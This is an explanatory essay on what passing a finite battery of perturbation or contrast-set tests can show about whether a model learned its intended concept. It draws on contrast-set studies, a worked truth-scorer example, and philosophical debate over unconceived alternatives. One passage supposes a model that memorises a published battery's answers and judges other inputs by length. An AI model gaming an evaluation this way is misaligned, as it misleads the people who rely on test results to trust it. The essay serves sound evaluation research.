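# What Finite Perturbation Tests Can Certify About a Learned Concept

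## What a perturbation test is, and what passing one is taken to show

A perturbation test, or edit test, checks what a machine-learning model responds to. The tester takes an input with a known correct answer, changes it in a controlled way, and checks whether the model answers the changed input correctly. Some changes should alter the answer and others should not. Researchers use these tests, mostly on systems that process language, to find out whether a model has learned the rule its designers intended (the intended concept) or a different rule that gives the same answers on most of the available data. They usually use a finite set of tests together, called a battery. The question is how much passing a battery reveals about the rule behind a model's answers.

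### Why a high test score leaves the rule open

Developers usually grade a model by splitting a dataset at random, training on the larger part and measuring accuracy on the rest, the held-out data. A high held-out score shows that the model has done more than memorise its training examples, but not which rule it follows, because any quirk in how people assembled the dataset appears in both parts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about detectors of fake news and sarcasm. If text length helps to predict the label (the answer the dataset counts as correct), a detector can score well by using length alone, and a random split cannot reveal this.

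Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, used a corpus of about 45,000 news articles. The genuine articles all came from one newswire, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma first removed the obvious clues, including the agency's name, which appeared in 99 percent of the genuine articles and almost none of the fakes. A simple classifier using word frequencies still reached an F1 score of 0.99 on held-out articles (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). Deleting the thousand most predictive words only lowered a similar classifier's score to 0.93. The remaining clues were matters of house style, with "said" and the names of weekdays marking the genuine articles and "video" and "featured image" marking the fakes. Holding out the most recent articles instead of a random share barely changed the results.

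Verma then tested the classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements. They ranked a false statement above a true one in 54 to 57 percent of pairs, where guessing gives 50. Some of the drop in performance may come from the change of material, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and the news articles several hundred. The study is also a preprint by one independent author. But the original corpus alone is enough to show the underlying problem. All of its genuine articles, and only those, come from the newswire, so no held-out part of it can distinguish a model that tracks truth from one that tracks the publisher.

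House style, length and the presence of a particular word are surface features, which one can identify in an input without understanding it. A surface feature is spurious if it predicts the label but isn't what makes the label correct, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Spurious features can also occur in well-made corpora. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to train several models that perform about equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data, so the familiar data did not determine which rule they learned.

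### Edits that should change the answer, and edits that should not

Suppose a developer builds a scorer that should accept an answer to a factual question exactly when the answer's claim is true. This scorer is related to the reward models that developers use to train language models. Four yes/no features describe each answer: whether its claim is true, whether it is long, whether its tone is confident, and whether it cites a source. The intended concept, f\*, depends only on whether the claim is true. Suppose also that careful people wrote the true answers in the training data, so these were nearly always long, confident and sourced, while the false answers were none of these.

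The scorer could have learned a rival, which is a rule other than the intended concept. Three simple rivals are "accept if long", "accept if confident" and "accept if sourced". All three fit the training data about as well as f\* does.

Edits to an answer distinguish the intended concept from its rivals. Before any edits, a long, confident answer that gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and cites an encyclopedia satisfies the intended concept and every rival. The table shows what happens when the tester changes one of its features at a time.

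| Version of the answer | Correct verdict | Accept if long | Accept if confident | Accept if sourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Cut to one sentence | accept | **reject** | accept | accept |
| Rewritten in a hesitant tone | accept | accept | **reject** | accept |
| Citation deleted | accept | accept | accept | **reject** |
| "Sydney" in place of "Canberra" | reject | **accept** | **accept** | **accept** |

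Bold marks a wrong verdict. Shortening exposes the length rule, hedging exposes the confidence rule, and deleting the citation exposes the source rule. These are label-keeping edits because the claim stays true. Swapping the city is a label-changing edit, and it exposes all three rules at once because it changes the truth of the claim but none of the features the rules use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a testing method for language systems named CheckList, calls the first kind of check an invariance test, where the model's prediction should stay the same, and the second a directional expectation test, where it should change in a stated way.

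*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) gives the reasoning behind label-keeping edits: rewording should not affect a model that reasons over content, so sensitivity to rewording is a sign that the model relies on the words themselves. Passing such edits is weaker evidence than failing them, however, because a scorer that accepts everything gets the first four rows of the table right and errs only on "Sydney".

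Some testers drop the correct labels and check only whether the model agrees with itself across versions, which takes less work but is a weaker test. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) sorts a model's answers into four groups by whether they hold steady under edits and whether they are right. No measure of agreement can distinguish the steady, wrong answers from the steady, right ones, so a battery needs known correct answers. It also needs edits that keep the label as well as edits that change it. If a tester always falsified answers by cutting them down to a short wrong sentence, a rule that judges answers by length would pass.

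### Contrast sets

Linguists have long used pairs of words that differ in a single sound to show that the sound matters to meaning. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general method for testing language models. A contrast set consists of an ordinary test item, called the pivot, and slightly different versions of it written by experts. Most of these edits change the correct label.

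The formal version uses a distance d between inputs. Around a pivot x, consider every input x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, each paired with its correct label y′. The contrast set C(x) is a sample of those pairs. A model is contrast-consistent on the set if its prediction ŷ equals y′ for every member:

contrast consistency on C(x) = 1 if ŷ(x′) = y′ for all (x′, y′) in C(x), and 0 otherwise.

A model's consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it gets every example right. The reported figures count the pivot as one of those examples. Consistency is stricter than accuracy. On the pair "Canberra" and "Sydney", a scorer that follows any of the three rivals gets one of the two right, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero.

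Nobody has a good formula for the distance between two paragraphs, so Gardner and colleagues relied on experts to judge the distance and choose the samples. They built contrast sets for ten existing datasets, with edits by researchers who knew each dataset well and in most cases had created it. A typical edit turned a film review from scathing to admiring while keeping most of its sentences, or changed "twice the number of dogs" to "three times the number of dogs" in a statement about two photographs. Most edits took one to three minutes each.

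The editors wrote the items without seeing any model's output. If they had seen it, the items would have drifted towards one system's weaknesses and revealed little about the task. The finished sets were then used to test models that were at or near the best available at the time.

| Dataset and task | Original test | Contrast set | Drop | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: statements about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
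| IMDb: positive or negative film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 77.8 |
| MATRES: which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 9.9 | 40.6 |
| UD English: what a prepositional phrase attaches to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM: for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 78.8 |
| DROP: arithmetic over a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0 |
| Quoref: who or what an expression refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 29.9 |
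| ROPES: applying causes and effects to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO: how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |

The datasets use different metrics, so the rows are not directly comparable. Every score fell, by 4.6 to 25.7 points, and consistency ranged from 8.0 to 78.8 percent.

Low consistency follows partly from low accuracy, since a model that is often wrong will seldom get a whole set right. But low accuracy alone doesn't explain the parsing result. Each set in that test had one pivot and one edit, such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". The phrase "with local US commanders" attaches to "talks", while "with great urgency" attaches to "demanded". If the parser's errors on the two sentences had been independent,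 it would have got both right about 30 percent of the time (0.647 × 0.460). It got both right only 17.3 percent of the time, as one would expect if it mostly chose the same attachment whatever the phrase contained.

Models might score lower on edited items only because those items are harder or badly labelled. To check this, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original items and their edited counterparts from each of four datasets, with nobody answering items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. For the first three, this is fairly convincing evidence against that explanation. On Quoref, the human drop is nearly half the size of the model's, so difficulty probably explains some of the model's drop. The check did not cover DROP or MC-TACO, where models lost the most.

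### Edit tests on language models in 2025 and 2026

The models in that study are long obsolete, but the method is still used and has spread to other areas. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) plants contradictions in more than 7,500 real contracts to test legal reasoning, and *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies* (Anwar, Gupta and Thomason, 2025) applies contrast sets to robots that follow spoken or written instructions.

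Language models now write many of the edits, and people check the results, as in *FLUKE* (2025). This makes it more urgent to say when an edit keeps the label. *Brittlebench* (2026) counts an edit as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the edit removes no information needed to reach it. A language model judges samples of every kind of edit, and three expert annotators check the riskiest kinds, such as typos and merged words.

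Edits that keep the label can be very simple. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) replaces the names in school math problems, or changes "$5" to "5 dollars", and counts the cases where a model solves the original but fails the variant. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) rewrote questions in logically equivalent forms, for instance by using double negation. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.9 percent on the base questions and 60.3 percent on the consistency measure.

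Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested both kinds of edit on the same logic problems. They translated each problem into symbols, changed an operator (an "or" to an "and", say), found the new correct answer with a theorem prover, and used a language model to translate the result back into English. On FOLIO, a set of first-order logic problems, single label-keeping edits changed the accuracy of seven open models by at most about 6 points. Label-changing edits lowered the same models' accuracy by 4.7 to 29.3 points, and in 16 to 42 percent of those cases the model gave the answer to the unedited problem. The models are small, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

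The same experiments show why one should score item by item. After one label-keeping edit, 16 percent of the problems flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right for the largest model, Gemma3-27B. Its accuracy only moved from 81.2 to 82.1 percent, because the flips in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

Larger commercial models from 2025 also missed edits that mattered. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested six of them on 50 programming problems after swapping pivotal words, such as "max" for "min". A program that followed the edit should fail the original problem's tests, but only 54 percent of the generated programs failed them. Even that figure overstates how often the models followed the edits, because broken programs would fail too. When the study deleted 90 percent of the problem text but kept the function's descriptive name, 85 percent of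 programs still passed. The models were evidently relying more on familiarity with the problems than on the text they were given.

Models sometimes pass every item in a battery. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether detectors of misogyny in mixed Hindi and English can tell a writer who uses abusive language from one who quotes or condemns it. One language model matched the correct label on all 416 items. The paper calls this an optimistic ceiling because the distinction between use and mention was in view from the start of the run.

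### From a passed battery to a learned concept

Readers may draw a conclusion about the model as well as the items from a result like 416 out of 416. Gardner and colleagues recommended that new datasets come with contrast sets so that their makers could state in advance when they would be "satisfied that a model has acquired the dataset's intended capabilities". They took the high consistency on IMDb and PERSPECTRUM as a sign that models already captured the relevant phenomena fairly well, although they concede in the same paper that a contrast set can only count against a model. The question is whether passing the battery shows that a model has the concept.

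A model can reach a correct answer through the wrong rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models 480 grid puzzles, each built around a simple idea such as "inside and outside", and asked for the underlying rule along with the solution. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the least frequent values, sorting their number codes and returning the second smallest, which fitted every demonstration and gave the right output. For OpenAI's o3, about 27 percent of correct solutions came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent for people. The comparison is rough because people saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and about 19 percent of the human rules could not be classified. A model also may not have used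 the rule it stated, although the stated rules matched the outputs in over 90 percent of the cases the team examined.

Let f be the rule the model actually follows, which assigns an answer to every possible input. Let B be the battery, and let X be all the inputs the designers care about. Passing means that f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in B. Having the concept, as meant here, requires that f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in X. Certifying a model means establishing the second claim, but a test report by itself contains only the first.

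If B covers all of X, the two claims coincide, but covering all of X isn't feasible for free text. When B covers only part of X, the tester has to rule out the surviving rivals, which are the rules other than f\* that give the correct answer on every item in the battery. For the Canberra scorer, the tester needs grounds to believe that no rule except "accept if true" gets all five versions right, or at least none that this scorer could be following.

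## What passing a finite battery rules out, and how far it should raise confidence

### Counting the rules that survive

In the Canberra example, one can simply count the rules that get all five versions right. Four yes/no features make 2^4 = 16 possible kinds of answer. A rule gives each kind a verdict of accept or reject, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules, one of which is f\*. The survivors of a battery B are the rules that agree with f\* on every item in it:

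S(B) = { g : g(x) = f\*(x) for all x in B }

Each new item settles the verdict on only one kind of answer, so it halves the number of remaining rules. After m different items, 2^(16−m) rules are left. The Canberra battery consists of a pivot and four single edits. A more thorough tester could add the six double edits, which change two features at once, for example by shortening the answer and deleting its citation.

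| Battery | Items | Surviving rules | Rivals among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 | 65,536 | 65,535 |
| Pivot only | 1 | 32,768 | 32,767 |
| Pivot and 4 single edits | 5 | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pivot, 4 single edits and 6 double edits | 11 | 32 | 31 |
| All 16 kinds of answer | 16 | 1 | 0 |

Testing all 16 kinds certifies the scorer only because the example is defined so that nothing except the four features matters. Suppose the scorer might also respond to whether an answer contains a numbered list. There are then 32 kinds of answer and about 4.3 billion possible rules. If a tester tries all 16 original combinations but never includes a list, 2^16 = 65,536 rules still fit the results, as many as there were in the smaller problem before any testing. With 20 features there are over a million kinds of answer, and a battery that tests 1,000 of them leaves 2^1,047,576 rules.

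The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes the same pattern for curves drawn through points on a graph. Each new point rules out infinitely many curves, but infinitely many others still fit. According to the entry, little follows from this for science, because scientists rarely just fit curves to points. The comparison suits perturbation tests better than it suits science, since a model's rule is a function and each test item shows that function's value at one input.

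For any kind of answer that the eleven-item battery leaves out, exactly half of the 32 surviving rules accept it and half reject it. A tester who considered all 65,536 rules equally likely would therefore have no reason, after eleven passes, to expect the right verdict on a twelfth test. To expect it, the tester has to believe that some rules are more likely than others.

### A rival that survives eleven items

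Some of the rules that the battery doesn't rule out are ones a scorer could plausibly learn. Suppose the pivot is a true answer that is short, plain (not confident in tone) and uncited. The rule "accept if the claim is true, or if the answer is both long and confident" fits the original training data, in which the true answers were nearly always long and confident and the false ones were neither.

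This rule passes the pivot, all four single edits and all six double edits. The claim is true in seven of these eleven items, and the rule correctly accepts them. The claim is false in the other four, and the rule correctly rejects them. Making the claim false uses one of the two permitted changes, so at most one other feature can change, and the answer is never both long and confident.

The rule errs on two of the 16 kinds of answer, namely false answers that are long and confident, with or without a citation. A developer would especially want a scorer to reject these. Reaching one from this pivot takes at least three changes. But if the tester starts from a false, long, plain answer, making the tone confident is enough to switch the rule's verdict to "accept", while the correct verdict remains "reject".

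Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" in the original answer, which was long, confident and sourced, would also have exposed this rule. But the eleven items around the Canberra pivot do not rule out another rival, "accept if the claim is true and the answer is long, confident or sourced". This rule rejects a true answer with none of the three surface features. That answer is the pivot of the other battery and is more than two changes from the Canberra pivot, so the eleven items there do not include it. In this small example the two batteries together cover all 16 kinds, so a scorer that passes both must follow f\*. Eleven items around each of two very similar pivots would have covered fewer kinds.

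### What the tester can and cannot say about unlisted rivals

A battery can rule out rival rules that its author never thought of. The five Canberra items eliminate 63,488 rules, although the tester had only three in mind. One of the others is "accept if an odd number of the four features are present", which fails because it rejects the original answer, where all four are present.

Every rule that agrees with f\* on the items survives the battery, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The tester can easily check a rule once it is written down, but cannot tell whether the battery eliminated a plausible rule that nobody has written down. The number of eliminated rules does not help much, since most of them are arbitrary patterns of verdicts that no developer would worry about.

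One can also construct a survivor for any incomplete battery, such as the rule "give the correct answer on these items, and judge everything else by length". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits André Kukla with suggesting that one can invent a similar rival to any theory, on which the world obeys the theory when someone observes it and behaves differently otherwise. Such rivals cast doubt on all knowledge equally, which is a reason to ignore them in science. But a model could learn a rule like the one above in ordinary training, if the training data include a published battery and the model learns the answers to those particular items.

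Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model mislabels some inputs near the pivot, but a pass cannot confirm that it labels all of them correctly, because annotators cannot label every nearby input. They describe the result as an upper bound on how well the model matches the correct labeling there, and point out that ordinary test sets and other kinds of edit have the same limit.

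The eleven items include every input within two feature changes of the pivot. The rule about long and confident answers labels all of them correctly but errs three changes away, so more edits within two changes would not expose the error. Gardner and colleagues build sets around many pivots, which can expose such errors as long as some pivots lie near the inputs where a rival goes wrong.

### Unconceived alternatives

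A tester makes an eliminative inference when they list rivals to the intended concept, see each one fail, and conclude that the model has the intended concept. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, illustrates this with a murder mystery. One of five people in a secluded manor must be the killer, and evidence clears four, so the fifth did it. The reasoning is sound because the list of suspects is complete.

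In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists are often not entitled to assume they have listed every serious alternative to a theory. Other philosophers had tried to prove that every theory has a rival that no possible evidence could distinguish from it. Stanford found those attempts unconvincing, but he thought the problem arises even without such rivals. Whenever scientists have to decide whether to believe a theory, he argued, there is probably a serious alternative that fits the existing evidence as well and that nobody has conceived. Later evidence may decide between the two, but by then there will be another unconceived alternative.

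Stanford supports this with examples from history. Mechanics passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, Newton's and then the present one. At each stage, the evidence for the accepted theory also supported successors that nobody had yet imagined. His 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* examines nineteenth-century work on heredity in detail. Darwin assumed that parents' features directly produce similar features in their offspring. He did not consider that a common cause, the hereditary material, might produce both. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too, and that they should not believe fundamental theories that rest on elimination from an incomplete list.

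Testing a model has two advantages over studying nature. The designers know the intended concept, and a new input takes little effort to try. So a rival is easy to eliminate once someone has suggested it. But neither advantage gives the tester a complete list of rivals, and the list of edits may also have gaps. Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, applies Stanford's reasoning to experiments and methods as well as theories, and an edit nobody has thought of trying is a small case of an unconceived experiment.

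Stanford's critics mostly accept that scientists overlook alternatives, but dispute what follows from this. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, calls the argument "something of a novel red herring" because one can believe parts of a theory without believing all of it. Physicists of the last century held very different theories of the electron, but they all believed in negative charge and could systematically manipulate things that had it. Stanford had objected that philosophers could pick out the lasting parts of a theory only with hindsight, but Chakravartty thinks such detailed causal knowledge identifies them in advance.

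A tester can likewise retreat to a weaker claim. Passing the Canberra battery establishes that a scorer does not simply accept long answers, and no rival explanation the tester has failed to think of can undermine that result. This may be useful to a developer who was worried about length, but it falls well short of certifying the intended concept, because the scorer could still use length together with something else.

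Magnus thinks Stanford has found a real problem but objects to applying it to all of science at once. An alternative can be compatible with the evidence without having equal support from it. In 1785, nobody could have observed the difference between Newton's mechanics and special relativity, because every object physicists could study moved too slowly. But physicists who heard of relativity then would have been right to set it aside, given everything else they knew. Magnus thinks one has to ask in each case whether scientists have good reason to believe they have considered all the serious possibilities.

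This corrects the counting argument. A surviving rival need not be as probable as f\*, and 2,047 survivors may together deserve very little belief. But in Magnus's example, physicists could reasonably have dismissed a possibility that was closer to the truth than the theory they held. Likewise, a tester may be right to disregard an odd rule without having shown that the model doesn't follow it.

A different objection is that Stanford's history does not show how many alternatives there are. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, compares scientists to people who are bad at noticing tigers, whose record does not show that there is usually a tiger nearby. Stanford's detailed cases all concern theories that science later replaced, so naturally he found an overlooked alternative in each. If serious alternatives are scarce, past mistakes are even encouraging,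 because scientists have fewer left to make.

Ruhmkorff also discusses an objection by Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith that a scientific community can find over time what individual scientists miss. The main historical cases involve three scientists within about 25 years. By the same reasoning, a battery that many independent groups have extended for years deserves more trust than one a single team wrote in a week.

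Ruhmkorff argues that Stanford has not shown that serious unconceived alternatives probably exist, but he concedes that Stanford's opponents have not shown that they probably don't. Anyone who moves from elimination to full belief therefore still seems to need a reason to think the list is complete. Philip Kitcher, another of Stanford's opponents, would wait until someone produces a rival before worrying about it. That may be sensible for a scientist who has to work with some theory in the meantime. But someone who certifies a model has to show that the remaining rivals are unlikely, and the fact that nobody has named one is not enough to show this.

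### Calculating the effect of a pass

The tester can represent the unlisted rivals with a single catch-all hypothesis, which is that the model follows some rule that is neither f\* nor on the list. Philosophers already use the term. Stanford returned to his argument in *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis* (2009) and asked in its subtitle whether scientists can test fundamental theories "against all serious alternatives".

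Let p be the tester's probability, before the tests, that the model follows f\*. Let c be the probability of the catch-all, and let s be the chance that the model would pass if the catch-all were true. The listed rivals have the remaining probability, 1 − p − c. Suppose that every listed rival fails at least one item, and that f\* is certain to pass because the labels are correct. Bayes' rule then gives

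P(f\* | pass) = p / (p + c × s)

The listed rivals have dropped out. What remains is a comparison between f\* and the part of the catch-all that would also pass.

Two testers both start with a probability of 0.3 for f\*. The confident tester gives the catch-all 0.1, expects half of it to pass, and ends with 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or about 0.86. The cautious tester gives the catch-all 0.4, expects four fifths of it to pass, and ends with 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.32), or about 0.48. The table includes the two intermediate cases.

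| Probability of the catch-all | Share of it that would pass | Probability of f\* after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 4/5 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 4/5 | 0.48 |

The model, the battery and the result are the same in every row. The pass always raises the probability of f\*, so "negative predictive power" should not be taken to mean that passing provides no evidence. Passing is evidence for f\* whenever some rival with a non-zero probability would have failed. But the cautious tester still thinks it slightly more likely than not that the model follows some other rule.

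To reach a probability of 0.95, the confident tester needs a battery that at most about 16 percent of the catch-all would pass, and the cautious tester needs one that at most about 4 percent would pass. Adding items that only the listed rivals would fail helps neither tester, because those rivals are already ruled out.

The share of rivals that would pass, s, is weighted by how probable each rival is. In the four-feature example, about one rival in 32 passes the five Canberra items. If the cautious tester spread the catch-all's probability evenly over all the possible rivals, s would be about 0.03, and the probability of f\* after a pass would be 0.96. An even spread is unrealistic because training favours rules that fit the training data. f\* fits those data too, so a rule that training might produce will tend to agree with f\* far more often than a rule picked at random. For example, the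 rule about long and confident answers agrees with f\* on 14 of the 16 kinds of answer, and it passed all eleven items around the short, plain pivot.

Thinking of a new rival and testing for it can therefore raise the probability of f\* more than running many new tests. Suppose that 0.12 of the 0.32 surviving in the cautious tester's catch-all belongs to that rule. Someone writes the rule down, the tester runs the edit that makes a false, long answer confident, and the scorer correctly rejects the answer. If the rest of the catch-all would also pass this item, the probability of f\* rises from 0.48 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.20) = 0.60. Writing the rule down did not lower the probability of f\*, because the rule took its share from the catch-all. A tester who had given the catch-all no probability would have had none set aside for the new rule.

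This procedure doesn't guarantee that the tester will eventually find the right rule. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) examines a formal system by Wenmackers and Romeijn in which a reasoner adds new statistical hypotheses as people propose them. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning guarantees that the reasoner's probabilities will come to agree with the true hypothesis if it is on the list from the start. The paper shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's system loses this guarantee, and offers a modified system that keeps a version of it.

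Both testers may be reasonable. In a later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff argues that scientists with no evidence for or against the existence of plausible unconceived alternatives may rationally be more optimistic or more pessimistic about their best theories. That seems acceptable for personal beliefs, but it is awkward for a certificate, because whether a model received one would depend on who had tested it. The confident tester needs some evidence for choosing 0.1.

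### Whether anything justifies a small catch-all

If capable people have looked hard for further rivals and found none, that may be evidence that few exist. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, study this reasoning for scientific theories. They assume that an alternative is no harder to find when there are more of them, that a theory is no more likely to be adequate when it has more alternatives, and that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives. From these and a few technical assumptions, they prove that failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory agrees with all past and future observations. The result holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, provided that the person isn't certain of it.

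They count two theories that differ only in the value of a parameter as one theory. A tester could similarly treat "accept if longer than 80 words" and "accept if longer than 90 words" as one length rule. This leaves far fewer serious rivals than a count of all possible rules would suggest, although the tester must still check that the items exclude every version of a rule.

However, a search may also fail because the problem was too hard for the searchers. Suppose there are either few or many plausible unlisted rivals, the searchers are either good or poor at finding them, and the four combinations are equally likely. Suppose also that the searchers have the following chances of finding nothing.

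| | Good searchers | Poor searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Few rivals | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Many rivals | 0.10 | 0.90 |

After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the rivals are few rises from 0.5 to 0.64, and the probability that the searchers are poor rises from 0.5 to 0.67. These numbers are only an illustration, but Dawid and colleagues also argue more generally that a failed search can support the claim that the problem is too difficult more strongly than it supports the theory. A tester who relies on such a search needs some independent sign that the searchers are good, such as their success at finding rules planted in other models.

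Philosophers have also disputed the argument itself. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because it cannot convince an empiricist who doubts that non-empirical evidence can confirm a theory. Dawid, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, defends the starting probabilities that the argument needs to have a significant effect as plausible in a successful research field. To use this defence, a tester would have to show that finding the rules behind models' answers is such a field.

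The tester could also look at past models. Suppose the last ten scorers that a developer built in the same way all passed similar batteries, but auditors later found an unlisted rule in four of them. A large catch-all would then be more reasonable than a small one. This is Stanford's historical argument on a smaller scale, and Ruhmkorff's criticism applies to it. Counting only the scorers that turned out badly would be a mistake, but the other six are hard to classify because the auditors' own tests may have missed something. Such a record is therefore better at justifying a large catch-all than a small one.

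Simplicity is another candidate, and it seems to complement edit tests well. Simple rivals, such as "accept if long", fail the Canberra battery, and the rivals that pass are more complicated than f\*. The original answer and its "Sydney" version share all their surface features but need different verdicts, so any rule that passes has to use truth, and any rival that passes has to combine truth with at least one surface feature. If complicated rules are improbable before any testing, the catch-all may be small.

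Philosophers disagree about whether simplicity is evidence of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. V. O. Quine held that people revise their beliefs in ways that favour simplicity and familiarity, and he regarded these virtues as pragmatic. Ruhmkorff reports a more hopeful view from Richard Boyd, who holds that a theory is plausible only if it fits well with independently supported theories, which limits the number of candidates. Ruhmkorff also cites John Earman's view that a careful survey of the possibilities could show that plausible unconceived alternatives are improbable. Bas van Fraassen, by contrast, thinks many theories that nobody has formulated explain the evidence at least as well as the best existing ones.

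For a trained model, the dispute is about whether training tends to produce simple rules, rather than whether nature is simple. Researchers can test for this tendency by experiment. If it is strong enough, simplicity would be good evidence about which rule a model follows, even if Quine was right about science in general.

But such a tendency would favour f\* only if f\* is simple for the model. In the Canberra example, "accept if true" looks as simple as "accept if long" because the example provides truth as a ready-made feature. A real scorer receives only text. It can measure length by counting, but it needs a great deal of knowledge about the world to judge truth. A rule that replaces truth with something easier to judge, such as whether the claim is a familiar combination of words, may be simpler than f\* and still pass all five items.

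Gardner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small artificial dataset in which the correct boundary between two labels is complicated. When the sample has systematic gaps, a simple boundary does well on both the sample and held-out data from it. A model that favors simple boundaries would then be led away from the correct rule. They find similar regularities in real datasets. In DROP, the collection of arithmetic questions about passages, "2" is the most common answer to questions that begin with "How many", and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the text.

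To justify a small catch-all, the tester would therefore need to know how often this kind of training, on these data, produces each of the rules that survive the battery. General knowledge of how networks learn would not be enough. The method in *Predicting is not Understanding* cannot provide those frequencies, because it trains models to differ from one another.

A developer could train the scorer many times from different random starting points and estimate how often each rule appears. But to identify each model's rule, the developer would have to test it on inputs where the surviving rules disagree, and would again miss any difference no one had thought to test. A small catch-all is easier to defend if the developer has independent grounds for restricting the possible rules, or will accept a statistical bound on errors. Otherwise, the most useful information may be about the training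 data. The Canberra scorer's training data contained hardly any long, confident false answers, and so did little to favor f\* over a rule that accepts such answers.

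## The argument that every single-word correlation is spurious

A tester who worries about rivals such as "accept if long" wants to know which of the features that predict the label are spurious. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. The paper also offers a theory of when edits like those in the contrast-set study, which Matt Gardner had led a year earlier, remove these correlations.

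### Competency problems

The theory describes a text by yes/no features x_1 to x_d, where x_i = 1 if the text contains the i-th word of the vocabulary. The label y is 1 or 0, for instance positive or negative for a film review. A task is a competency problem if

p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = 0.5 for every i.

In such a task, learning that a text contains a certain word leaves both labels equally likely. With three labels, each would have a probability of one third.

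Four short reviews are enough to meet the condition: "amazing" and "not terrible", which are positive, and "terrible" and "not amazing", which are negative. Each of the three words appears in one positive and one negative review, so no single word predicts the sentiment, although the whole review determines it.

A real review that contains "amazing" is more likely than not to be positive. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues accept this, and agree that a company that only wants to sort reviews should use the correlation. But they think it reflects how people happen to write reviews. Someone who knows English also knows that "amazing" can occur in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence, and would not judge a review by that word alone. Meaning comes from how words combine, so a model that scores well by counting words has not shown the ability the test was supposed to measure.

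This argument is a good reason to build tests in which "amazing" appears equally often with both labels, but a weaker reason to believe that the word carries no information. A fluent reader who saw only that word would sensibly guess that the review is positive. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that nearly every word will correlate with the label, so only knowledge of the subject can identify the harmful correlations.

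The argument also has no clear reason to stop at single words. *Competency Problems* concedes that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) extends the argument to some combinations of words, because a model that can exploit single words can exploit those too. "Not amazing" is a fairly reliable sign of a negative review, but a reader who knows English would not rely on those two words alone either. Yet the text as a whole does determine the label, so correlations between combinations of words and the label have to count as legitimate at some point, which the definition doesn't specify.

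### How a small bias in collecting data creates a correlation

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues show that a dataset for a competency problem will still contain words correlated with the label if the people who collect the examples have even slight preferences. They imagine a collector who draws examples from an unbiased source. Whenever an example contains word i and has the negative label, the collector discards it with probability r and draws again. Nobody works like this, but the procedure roughly imitates the result of habits such as copying the wording of the instructions.

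Let f be the share of examples in the unbiased source that contain the word. Half of them are positive, so positive examples with the word make up f/2 of the draws, and the collector keeps them all. Negative examples with the word also make up f/2, and the collector keeps a fraction 1 − r of them. Among the kept examples that contain the word, the positive share is therefore

p = (f/2) / (f/2 + (1 − r)f/2) = 1 / (2 − r).

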